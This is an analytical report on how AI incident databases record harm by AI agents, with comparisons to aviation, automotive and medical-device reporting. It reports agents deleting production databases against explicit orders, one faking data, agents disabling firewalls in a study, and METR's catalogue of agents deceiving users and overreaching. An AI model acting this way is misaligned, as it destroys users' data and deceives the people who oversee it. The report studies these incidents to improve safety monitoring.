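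The AIID's work is unusually easy to check. The database keeps the text of its sources, redirects retired incident numbers to the records that replaced them, and can be downloaded in full. Its rules are also public, so an outsider can argue that an editor applied them wrongly. But the editors depend on what other people publish, and they have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could be recorded as one incident or as a separate incident for every family, and some information is lost either way.

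### AIM: news stories sorted by language models

The OECD began the first phase of its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) in 2023. AIM has no public submission form yet, though one is in development. Its cases come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into clusters called events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the later steps.

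Software retrieves about 1,000 clusters of articles a day that mention AI topics. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using the OECD's definitions. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the cluster takes the most common label. For example, a cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.

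Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles, each from a different outlet. Software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the cluster becomes a new entry. An entry typically has labels for the country, the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and how much the system could do without a human. It also shows a model-written reason for its classification.

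The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. The hazards include a bank chief executive's warning that AI could lead to job losses and the US Air Force's plan to deploy at least 1,000 combat drones. The monitor's models classified both as hazards under the OECD's definition, although neither caused any harm.

AIM's advantages are breadth and speed. Its entries for two weeks of September 2026 cover events in Argentina, Brazil, India, Spain and Taiwan, among other places, and nobody had to submit them. On 2 September, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-changing software. AIM's entry has that date, and AIM's software normally processes events within four days. In mid-November, the scam was still among the AIID's newest records.

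The OECD says it doesn't verify the facts in its database. Some mistakes are obvious. An entry dated 4 September combines a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which have little in common besides OpenAI. The reason given for the entry's classification covers only the agents' posts on outside websites.

AIM can also split one event into several. It adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. The gym case happened in April and reached the national news in August, and a lawsuit might follow next year. The AIID would keep all of this coverage under one incident number, but AIM could easily end up with two or three entries.

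### The AIAAIC Repository

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the repository began in June 2019 as a private project about the reputational risks of AI, and later became an independent public resource. It accepts submissions from the public, and its curators decide what to include.

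Its rule for what to include reflects this origin. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that has come to public attention and has done harm or might do so. Potential harm is therefore enough, as it is for AIM, but the definition also requires publicity. The repository also includes controversies, and it covers algorithms and automation that people might not call AI.

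This wide scope is useful to researchers who don't want to settle what counts as AI before they search. AIAAIC publishes the repository as an open spreadsheet that anybody can copy and filter. Its records are less exact than the AIID's in some respects. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More*, an early comparison, lists an AIAAIC number, a description, the year, the country, the sector and the operator among the repository's main fields. AIAAIC's dates still give only the month or the year, so it can be hard to tell whether a record and a news story describe the same event.

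Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found 2,872 separate incidents in a merged dataset of the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, dating from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AIID can account for at most 1,828 of them, the highest number it had reached by mid-November. A researcher who consults only the AIID therefore misses at least 1,044 incidents that are in the AIAAIC.

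### The MIT tracker: new labels for old records

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AIID rather than looking for cases itself, and has a language model classify them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives its size as 1,600 incidents. The tracker exists because the AIID hosts several competing classification schemes but, according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the full database. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AIID had more than 750 incidents, and its two main schemes covered 214 and 188 of them.

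*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a model to classify AI incidents. A first request to the model produces a summary of the incident, a list of harms, and labels for the type of risk and its cause. A second request produces a severity rating for each of ten categories of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. This request contains only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had caused errors in the severity ratings. The tool stores a short justification for every decision.

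Consistent labels let users count, for example, the incidents that involved severe financial loss without reading 1,600 records. The severity scores need caution, however, because Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal check, in which two human experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The humans often disagreed about severity, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 did at least as well as this human baseline on all five classification schemes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions. They plan to run a larger study and reclassify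 the whole database.

Better labels can't add facts that are missing from the AIID's sources. The tracker's record pages list possible causes, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that a model identified them from reports of varying depth and reliability. If the reports about an agent that deleted a database don't include its instructions, any label for whether it followed them is a guess.

### Why the totals can't be compared

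| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC Repository | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Responsible AI Collaborative | OECD | AIAAIC, an independent initiative | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| Source of cases | Public submissions and published accounts | News articles | Public submissions and published accounts | The AIID |
| What gets in | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual or plausible harm | Actual or potential harm, and controversies | Incidents the AIID has admitted |
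| Who decides | Editors | Language models | Curators | The AIID's editors; a language model adds labels |
| One entry is | An event or continuous episode | One or more clusters of news articles | An incident or controversy | An AIID incident |
| Size | Numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | About 17,048 (September 2026) | At least 1,044 incidents beyond the AIID's | 1,600 (November 2026) |
| Main fields | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | Country, industry, harm type, people affected, autonomy | Year, country, sector, operator | Risk type, cause, severity |

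AIM has more than nine times as many entries as the AIID, but it has not necessarily found nine times as much harm, because its total includes warnings and plans and may count a long-running story more than once. The AIID's total leaves out hazards but includes near harms. The tracker's 1,600 incidents are already in the AIID, so adding all four totals counts them twice.

Allmendinger and colleagues had to deal with these differences before they could study what companies disclose. They first used a language model to remove AIM entries that involved no actual harm or in which AI played no causal role. They then used software to group records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and a model to identify which of these described the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and the AIAAIC and 6,129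 appeared only in AIM.

The figure of 9,001 is a better estimate of the number of publicly recorded incidents than any single database's total, but it depends on how the researchers handled doubtful matches. They told the model to keep records separate when it was unsure, because they preferred leaving a duplicate to losing an incident through a wrong match. Some duplicates therefore probably remain, most likely among AIM's entries, where the same story can reappear under a new headline months later.

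## Do the databases miss these cases, and at which step?

The databases' rules don't exclude harm by systems that worked. The OECD's definition lists use alongside malfunction, and AIAAIC's requires a disruption or a loss but not a defect. Atherton and McGregor tell the AIID's editors to include documented harm, "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". The 212 deleted accounts could qualify as accidental harm, or as negligent harm if the company should have checked its definition of an unused account. The databases may still favour malfunctions, because a wiped disk is a more obvious thing to report than a faulty rule that an agent carried out correctly.

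The databases' contents are also evidence against the suspicion. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, most of them from AIM and the rest from AIAAIC and the AIID, and gave each incident one main cause. Only 196 (15%) were technical failures of a model, while 297 were misuse and 59 were failures to protect data. The other 779 came from the way people had designed, deployed or governed the system. For example, Snap put a chatbot into an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

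Every category in the coding is a "failure mode", so coders could not record that nothing had failed. Agreement between the two coders on these categories was only 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. Even so, about 85% of these incidents have a main cause outside the model, so the databases are clearly not restricted to malfunctions. If they contain few harmful successes, their admission rules are probably not the main reason.

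### Where a case can drop out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to someone who will report it. Then the database's editors or software have to pick up the report and classify it as within scope. The losses multiply with each filter. The wording of the second filter fits poorly when an agent did what it was told, because people may see no failure to recognise.

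Software that watches for errors misses these cases at the first filter, because an agent that finishes its task reports success. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, so a deletion that went through would not trigger it. Cases in which a model ran without any error but returned a bad answer were often reported by users.

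These were faults in a service, such as slow responses and failed deployments, not cases of agents harming people. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which partly explains why their monitoring was limited. The 38.3% also excludes anything that neither people nor monitors detected. Still, the study suggests that if automated monitoring misses this many faults, it is unlikely to do better when an agent causes harm without any fault. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harm with diffuse effects at all, in which case detection depends on the people affected.

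Those people may not know that an agent was involved. The unpaid suppliers would probably hear that the payment system had a problem. The company's staff might reasonably trace the problem to the 180-day rule, correct the rule and close the matter without mentioning AI. If a local newspaper wrote about the late payments, AIM would still miss the story, because OECD software retrieves only news events tagged with AI-related concepts.

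Harm to outsiders is even harder to trace. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for its other users. The company receiving the queries can see the traffic but can't identify the account behind it. It could report an overload, but might not be able to say that an AI agent was the cause.

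Even when the deployer knows exactly what happened, the incident may go unpublished. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they come across in articles, so an event that nobody has written about is unlikely to be included. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database may underrepresent harm inside private organisations and harm "unfolding as ordinary administration", a description that fits the deletion of unused accounts.

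Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Jiao and colleagues write that public reporting favours acute events that are easy to take to court or turn into a news story, over harm that builds up slowly, stays private or comes to seem normal. They offer this as a caution about their 1,331 cases and didn't measure it, which would have required data on unreported cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, predicts that individual incidents will get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says that public attention to AI also increases reports, but that underreporting probably outweighs this. Such a decline would especially affect harmful successes, since many of them already look routine.

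A published case can still fall below the threshold for harm. Suppose the customer-retention agent from the first section makes 40,000 people spend an extra 20 minutes each cancelling a subscription, about 13,000 hours in total. Under the AIID's guide, a customer's annoyance is only "ordinary friction". For harm spread over many people, editors look for a specific deployment and decisions they can trace. If a source has only an overall statistic, they file the case as an issue rather than an incident until somebody identifies the underlying events. A class action that listed the obstructed cancellations might therefore lead editors to record the same harm as an incident, especially if customers had paid for another month.

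### Misuse, failure or security

A case that gets through all these steps may still get a misleading description. The deleted accounts don't fit neatly under any of the AIID's three lenses.

| Lens | What it covers | The 212 deleted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person or organisation intentionally uses AI to cause or assist harm | The administrator only wanted to remove unused accounts |
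| Failure | A system does something harmful that is contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations | The agent did the intended task, but whether it met reasonable expectations is arguable |
| Security | An attacker exploits a weakness or unsafe permissions | There was no attacker |

"Failure" is the closest fit, and whether it applies depends on whose expectations count. The suppliers reasonably expected to be paid, so from their side the event was a failure. But people rarely expect to be harmed, so by that standard almost any harm counts as a failure, however the agent behaved. If the administrator's expectations count instead, the answer depends on how much common sense to expect of the agent. The strict and loose definitions of harmful success differ on the same question.

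The case might also fit under the security lens. The guide's introduction to the lenses mentions systems that someone has "granted unsafe authority", which could describe an agent with permission to delete accounts permanently. But the guide's summary of the typical mechanism requires an attacker, so whether an editor could file the case under security depends on which passage they relied on.

None of this keeps a case out. Atherton and McGregor call the lenses analytical aids and don't make admission depend on them. The problem comes later, when a researcher sorts incidents by lens and finds the case among the failures or can't find it at all. The guide's suggested titles could have a similar effect. Its templates cover technical failures, misuse, legal filings, automated driving and algorithmic decisions, and an editor describing an agent that followed instructions might well choose the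 template for technical failures. But the guide also has a general template for describing only what the system did, and editors do write neutral titles. In one AI Incident Database title, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos "While Organizing User's Wife's Desktop". Readers can't tell from the title whether the agent misunderstood, disobeyed or did what the user had asked.

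### Causes supplied by a language model

Each AIM entry includes a model-written reason that only has to justify classifying the event as an incident or a hazard, but it can read like a finding about the cause. In OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the model wrote that the harm came from the system's "malfunction and misuse". "Malfunction" is fair, since the agent ignored explicit orders, but nothing in the entry suggests that Lemkin or anyone else misused it.

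Human editors wrote the AI Incident Database entry on the same event, and it has no such label. It mentions the repeated instructions not to make changes, so a reader can see that the agent disobeyed. But human editors can also guess at causes. A note on the entry points to a similar incident, in which a Google agent reportedly deleted files after "misinterpreting" a series of commands.

AIM's model uses the same word about PocketOS. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent made the deletion after "misinterpreting a routine task". In Crane's account, however, the task did not call for the deletion under any interpretation. The entry also reports significant data loss, although Railway restored the data within days. AIM's software writes the summary when it adds an entry, so it may have written this one before the recovery.

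The most misleading of these entries is OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit*, which covers a study of desktop agents that deleted databases and disabled firewalls while pursuing their tasks. The study appears to be the work on blind goal-directedness discussed in the first section. According to the model's explanation, the findings show realised harm from "malfunction or misuse". But the agents were running test tasks, and the AIID would normally exclude such results. Malfunction and misuse are also very different events, and the model evidently had no basis for choosing between them. Its explanation omits a third possibility, that some agents did exactly as instructed.

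Three entries are too few to show how often AIM's explanations are wrong, and AIM marks the text as AI-generated. The errors probably occur because news articles seldom include an agent's full instructions, and the model can substitute a familiar word from the OECD's definition for the missing details.

### Lists made for agents

A database designed for agents might separate these cases better. The largest one discussed here is the Agent Incident Registry (2026), which the company Enkrypt AI runs. Its paper, *The Agent Incident Registry*, describes 487 records of events that became public from 2022 to early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source that the researchers retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that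 supports it.

One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked all 487 records. This check could catch mistakes, but it couldn't measure whether two people would independently agree. The authors also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company some reason to find a lot of incidents, though anyone can trace a record back to its source.

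The registry separates harm that really happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, misuse or campaign seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Event that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Events without an adversary make up 19% of the records but 47% of those with realised harm. This is further evidence that databases can record harm when no adversary is involved. However, some of the 92 events involve vehicles and other physical machines. Among records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, 38 had no adversary, and 34 of those involved realised harm.

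This class is labelled "safety failure" in the registry, but its definition requires only that no adversary supplied the trigger. It covers disobedience such as Replit's, an error such as the one that erased Shumer's files, and a borderline harmful success such as Lemos's. Despite its name, it would also include an agent that followed its instruction perfectly and harmed somebody. A researcher would need to know what the agent was told and what it was allowed to do to separate these cases, but the registry doesn't provide this information. Its sources rarely describe the agent's authority well enough to analyse, and the field for tool access is blank in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources don't report how any safeguard performed.

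One of the registry's labels, tool misuse, comes close to harmful success. It is from a list of ten risks for agents by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The registry applies it when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges". This partly covers whether the agent had authority, although an agent can have a privilege without having approval to use it. The label doesn't record whether the agent followed its instruction, and "unsafely" already implies that the agent did something wrong. A record can also have several labels from the list, and software rules assigned many of them, so counting the records labelled tool misuse would not give the number of harmful successes.

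METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, deliberately excludes cases in which an agent did what it was told and caused harm. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the intended scope. More than half of the cases come from public documents, chiefly Anthropic's system cards, and most of the rest come from METR's own evaluations. This selection is sensible for studying whether agents might escape control, but anyone who took the 44 cases as typical of harm by agents would conclude that agents cause harm mainly by defying people.

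### Fifty records against five

Invented numbers can show how unequal reporting distorts a database. Suppose that agents cause 1,000 harmful malfunctions and 1,000 harmful successes in a year, and that 5% of the malfunctions but only 0.5% of the harmful successes reach the database. It gains 50 records of malfunctions and 5 of harmful successes. Harmful successes are half of the events but only 9% of the records, even though no editor rejected anything unfairly. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some kinds of event are more likely to be recorded than others. If editors then describe three of the five harmful successes as failures, a researcher looking for harm without failure will find two.

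Smaller disadvantages at each step can compound into a tenfold difference in reporting. If a case has to pass four filters, and a harmful success is 56% as likely as a malfunction to pass each one, it is about a tenth as likely to pass all four. The real rates are unknown, and they could be much closer together, since a company may be more willing to publicise harm from a badly written rule than harm from a product it built.

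A researcher can't tell from the records alone which is true. A year with 1,000 malfunctions and only 100 harmful successes, both reported at 5%, would also produce 50 records of malfunctions and 5 of harmful successes. For such problems, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends the economist Charles Manski's method of calculating the full range of answers that the missing data allow. In the first example, 1,945 of the 2,000 events are unreported. Even a researcher who knew there were 2,000 events, but knew nothing about the unreported ones, could conclude only that the share of harmful successes was between 0.25% and 97.5%.

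### How to measure the gap

None of the studies above compares how often harmful successes and malfunctions are reported, so it is plausible but unproven that databases miss harmful successes more often. The evidence for the problem with labels is stronger, because anyone can check AIM's explanations against the accounts they summarise. Researchers could measure how common the problem is using cases that are already public.

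Wang and colleagues' set of 695 incidents is a good starting point. They took 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AIID, selected those involving 98 agent products, and screened the results. Each incident had to involve an actual "failure or harm", so harm without a failure was enough for inclusion. Two coders could read the original sources for each incident without seeing the database's title or description. They would independently judge instruction, authority and result under both the strict and the loose definition, and could answer "cannot tell". Comparing their answers with the existing descriptions would show how many harmful successes are already in the databases and how many of these are described as failures.

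The researchers should also check a sample of the records that Wang and colleagues discarded. One screening rule excluded records of harm that didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. The unpaid suppliers never encountered the agent, so this rule might have excluded a case like theirs.

"Cannot tell" could well be the most common answer. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Getting mostly "cannot tell" answers would still be useful, because it would show that much of the problem is missing evidence rather than careless labeling.

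Recoding can't count cases that never reached a database. Overlap between databases is a weak basis for estimating how many there are, because the databases draw on many of the same articles. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals twice, but this method works best when the catches are independent. According to the registry, its own duplicates have the same problem and can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

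The more direct method is to start inside companies that use agents, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends working with them to obtain their private audit data. Researchers could classify harmful events from internal logs and support tickets, then check which ones had become public. At the invented rates above, 1,000 internal cases of each kind would yield only five public harmful successes. Few companies are likely to have that many internal cases on file, so several would have to pool their records.

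## How do other industries record harm when nothing has broken?

Companies that pool records of harm by agents must decide which events to include. If they include only faults, they leave out the 212 deleted accounts. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices have faced the same choice for decades, because a crew can fly a working aircraft into a mountain and a nurse can set a working pump to the wrong dose.

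### Controlled flight into terrain

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft was working. A controller had cleared it for the approach, which the pilots took as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. The controllers relied on the pilots to stay clear of high ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the early descent to unclear air traffic procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of each other's responsibilities.

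Investigators call this kind of accident controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), a shared vocabulary for accident databases, defines it as an in-flight collision or near collision with terrain, water or an obstacle "without indication of loss of control". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, produced the vocabulary with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of US officials and industry leaders.

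The definition depends on how the aircraft was flying, whatever its mechanical condition. One accident can have several codes, so an investigator who finds that a faulty altimeter misled the crew can add the code for an equipment malfunction. Other categories cover accidents in which the crew lost control of the aircraft, deliberate crashes (security events), and crop dusters that hit power lines (low-altitude operations).

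An incident's category can also depend on what the crew knew. For aeroplanes, CAST/ICAO reserve one category for collisions during take-off or landing in which the crew knew where the obstacle was but left too little room. The strict definition of harmful success likewise depends on what the agent could see.

The CFIT category groups accidents like TWA's that would be scattered among pilot error, poor charts, bad weather and misunderstood clearances if they were sorted by cause. In all of them, a controllable aircraft gets too close to the ground, which an instrument can detect. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm regardless of why the aircraft is there. The category also lets investigators in different countries count the same kind of accident and see whether such remedies are working. CAST/ICAO developed it specifically to support safety initiatives, and according to Flight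 Safety Foundation's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain (CFIT)*, ICAO treats it as one of three high-risk accident categories.

However, people had noticed the pattern and started to fix it well before they agreed on a formal category. US regulators required the first warning systems on large airliners soon after the TWA crash, and the vocabulary's list of revisions goes back only to 2004.

### Cars that work as designed

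Carmakers have separate standards for systems that malfunction and systems that are dangerous even when they work. The older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Its scope, as CSA Group reproduces it, includes interactions between these systems, but only when malfunctioning behaviour causes the hazard. The series assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended.

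An emergency braking system can mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard on a motorway even when none of its parts is faulty. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, which it attributes to "functional insufficiencies". These include gaps in the specification, such as an incomplete rule for how far cruise control should stay behind the car in front, and performance limits, such as a sensor's short range. An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a particular situation, called a triggering condition, makes the system behave dangerously.

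These terms fit the account-deleting agent quite well. The company's 180-day rule was a gap in the specification, and the payment program's unrecorded sign-ins were the triggering condition. If the account was named "supplier-payments" and the agent misinterpreted the name, its performance was insufficient too. Cases that meet the strict definition will therefore tend to involve only a gap in the specification, while cases that meet only the loose definition will usually also involve a limit on the agent's performance.

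ISO (2022) accepts that functional insufficiencies, such as a bad specification, could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different remedies. To fix the braking system, a manufacturer has to improve its recognition of signs, restrict where it operates, or change what the car does when recognition is uncertain. Replacing a part with an identical new one would leave the problem in place.

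ISO 21448 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but it defines misuse differently from the AI databases. ISO's term covers use the manufacturer didn't intend, including honest mistakes, but excludes use intended to cause harm. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a town, where the car then misses a stop sign, or might fall asleep when supposed to be supervising the system. The designer has to plan for both. By the same reasoning, the designer of a coding agent should expect users like Grigorev, who let a destructive command run because it sounded logical.

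ISO 21448 is a guide for engineers, so it doesn't create a public record of accidents. But the 2022 edition added a chapter on what manufacturers should do once a function is on the road, including monitoring incidents. ISO's catalogue lists the standard as due for revision.

### A crash report that needs no defect

In the United States, the public record of such crashes comes from an order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025. It applies to named manufacturers and operators, and covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to keep watching.

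A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if all of these are true:

- the crash happened on a public road in the United States
- the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it
- somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

For automated driving systems, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle has to be towed away. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly, including any with more than $1,000 of expected property damage. None of the conditions depends on a defect or on who was to blame. A collision between others also counts if someone alleges that the automated car's steering or braking contributed to it.

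The 30-second window allows for the time it takes to pass control between the car and the driver, and for drivers' confusion about who is driving. It also means a crash is still recorded if the system hands back control a second before impact. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. A news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the five-day reporting period, whether or not the company has verified it. Penalties for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

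In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep these requirements as they are. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejects calls to add near misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies, and mentions plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The order would otherwise lapse in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it.

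NHTSA collects the reports mainly to find defects, but it also uses them to judge whether manufacturers have designed for foreseeable misuse. A crash caused by a system with no defect in an unlucky situation will enter the data, but may not lead to an investigation.

### Medical harm before medical explanation

US rules for drug trials define an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated with a drug's use, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. If a volunteer faints, the doctor records it. Suppose 12 of 400 people on the drug faint, and so do 11 of 400 on a placebo. The drug probably didn't cause the fainting, but researchers could not have made this comparison if doctors had recorded only the cases they attributed to the drug.

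Once a medical device is in ordinary use, there is usually no comparison group to show whether it caused a harm. A possible link is enough under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), which requires hospitals to report a death or serious injury if a device "has or may have caused or contributed to" it. The FDA counts malfunction, poor design, labelling and user error among the ways a device can contribute. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5 into an infusion pump and the patient dies, the hospital must report the death even though the pump correctly delivered the dose entered. Several such reports might show that the pump's decimal point is too easy to miss.

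Manufacturers have the same duty, and must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. According to FDA's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, they have 30 days to report after learning of the event. They can't wait for proof, because even a professional's opinion may "reasonably suggest" that a reportable event has occurred, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

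Harm and malfunction are separate triggers, so neither depends on the other, but this leaves a gap when an event involves neither. If a colleague notices the nurse's 50 before the pump starts, nobody has been injured and nothing has malfunctioned, so the rules apparently require no report. The agent's deletions would fall into the same gap if the administrator restored the payment account on the last day of the month. CFIT is broader here because it includes near collisions by aircraft with nothing wrong with them.

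### Leveson's account of accidents without failures

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can arise from interactions among components that each work as specified. One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, the computer had just added a catalyst to the reactor and was only beginning to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It froze the settings and sounded the alarm, as specified. The cooling water stayed low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

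The computer did what its programmers had asked, and the programmers did what the plant's engineers had asked, so there was no broken part to find. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and a command that would be safe if the model were right can be dangerous when it is wrong. Lemos's agent ran a clean-up on a database it mistook for a test database, where the clean-up would have been safe.

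Leveson and John Thomas turned the theory into a method of analysis, which they describe in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The bibliography of ISO 21448 lists both books. The method identifies four ways a control action can be unsafe: a controller can fail to take it when needed, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

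Suppose a company tells an agent to hold payments to any supplier whose bank details change on or after Monday, until the supplier confirms the new details.

| Unsafe control action | What the agent does | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | It places no hold on an account that a fraudster changed on Sunday | The company pays the fraudster |
| Taken when dangerous | It holds a payment to a small supplier that really has changed banks | The supplier can't pay its staff on Friday |
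| Wrong time or order | It checks for changes at noon, after the bank has sent the morning's payments | The hold comes too late to stop a fraudulent payment |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It looks for confirmations once a month, as its schedule specifies | A supplier that confirmed on Tuesday waits four weeks |

The agent may be following its instructions in every row, but a software fault could also produce any of the four unsafe actions. An investigator can therefore describe the action before deciding whether anything was broken. However, the categories don't explain why the action happened, and the method is mainly for finding dangers in advance. Using it requires knowing who could give commands to whom and what each of them could see, which news reports about agents seldom make clear.

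### Recording the outcome first

In all these reporting schemes, an outcome triggers the report and investigators classify the cause later, although none follows this rule perfectly. A death with a pump attached or an airbag deployment with the automation engaged is enough to require a report. The FDA's rule on malfunctions is an exception, but it adds to the reports of harm and doesn't replace them. If a database for AI agents also used outcomes as the trigger, someone could record that suppliers went unpaid without first deciding whether the account-deleting agent had failed.

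NHTSA expects this to produce 9,574 submissions a year from about 110 companies, including 9,129 initial crash reports, or 25 a day. At roughly two hours each, the submissions take more than 19,000 hours a year. The regulator reduced the total when it stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. Its staff had found such reports less useful for deciding what to investigate, though an automated car can contribute to a collision by stopping in a bad place.

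The information about causes is also weak. Companies file early, when they often know little about the crash. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, some companies labelled driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. Companies can also ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that these may be critical details. An outsider would want these fields most when trying to tell whether the system malfunctioned or worked as designed in the wrong place. NHTSA can see the confidential text and investigate further, so the weakness mostly affects the public version.

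The reports also don't show how many miles each company drove. Suppose company A has 40 crashes in 10 million miles and company B has 20 in 1 million. B's total is half of A's, but its crash rate is five times as high. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order and says the reports are not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can request mileage during an investigation, but researchers can't calculate crash rates from the public reports alone.

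### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Exposure would be harder to measure for agents than for cars. A mile is the same length for every carmaker, but one agent's "task" may be a single email and another's a week of programming. Counting actions doesn't solve this, since deleting a storage volume and opening a web page each count as one action.

A 30-second window works because a crash follows quickly from whatever the car did. The suppliers would go unpaid four weeks after the agent deleted the accounts, and by then several other programs and people might have changed the payment system. A month-long window would include the deletion, but also every other payment problem at any company where an agent had recently accessed the accounts. The unpaid suppliers also can't see that an agent was involved, whereas crash investigators can usually find the cars.

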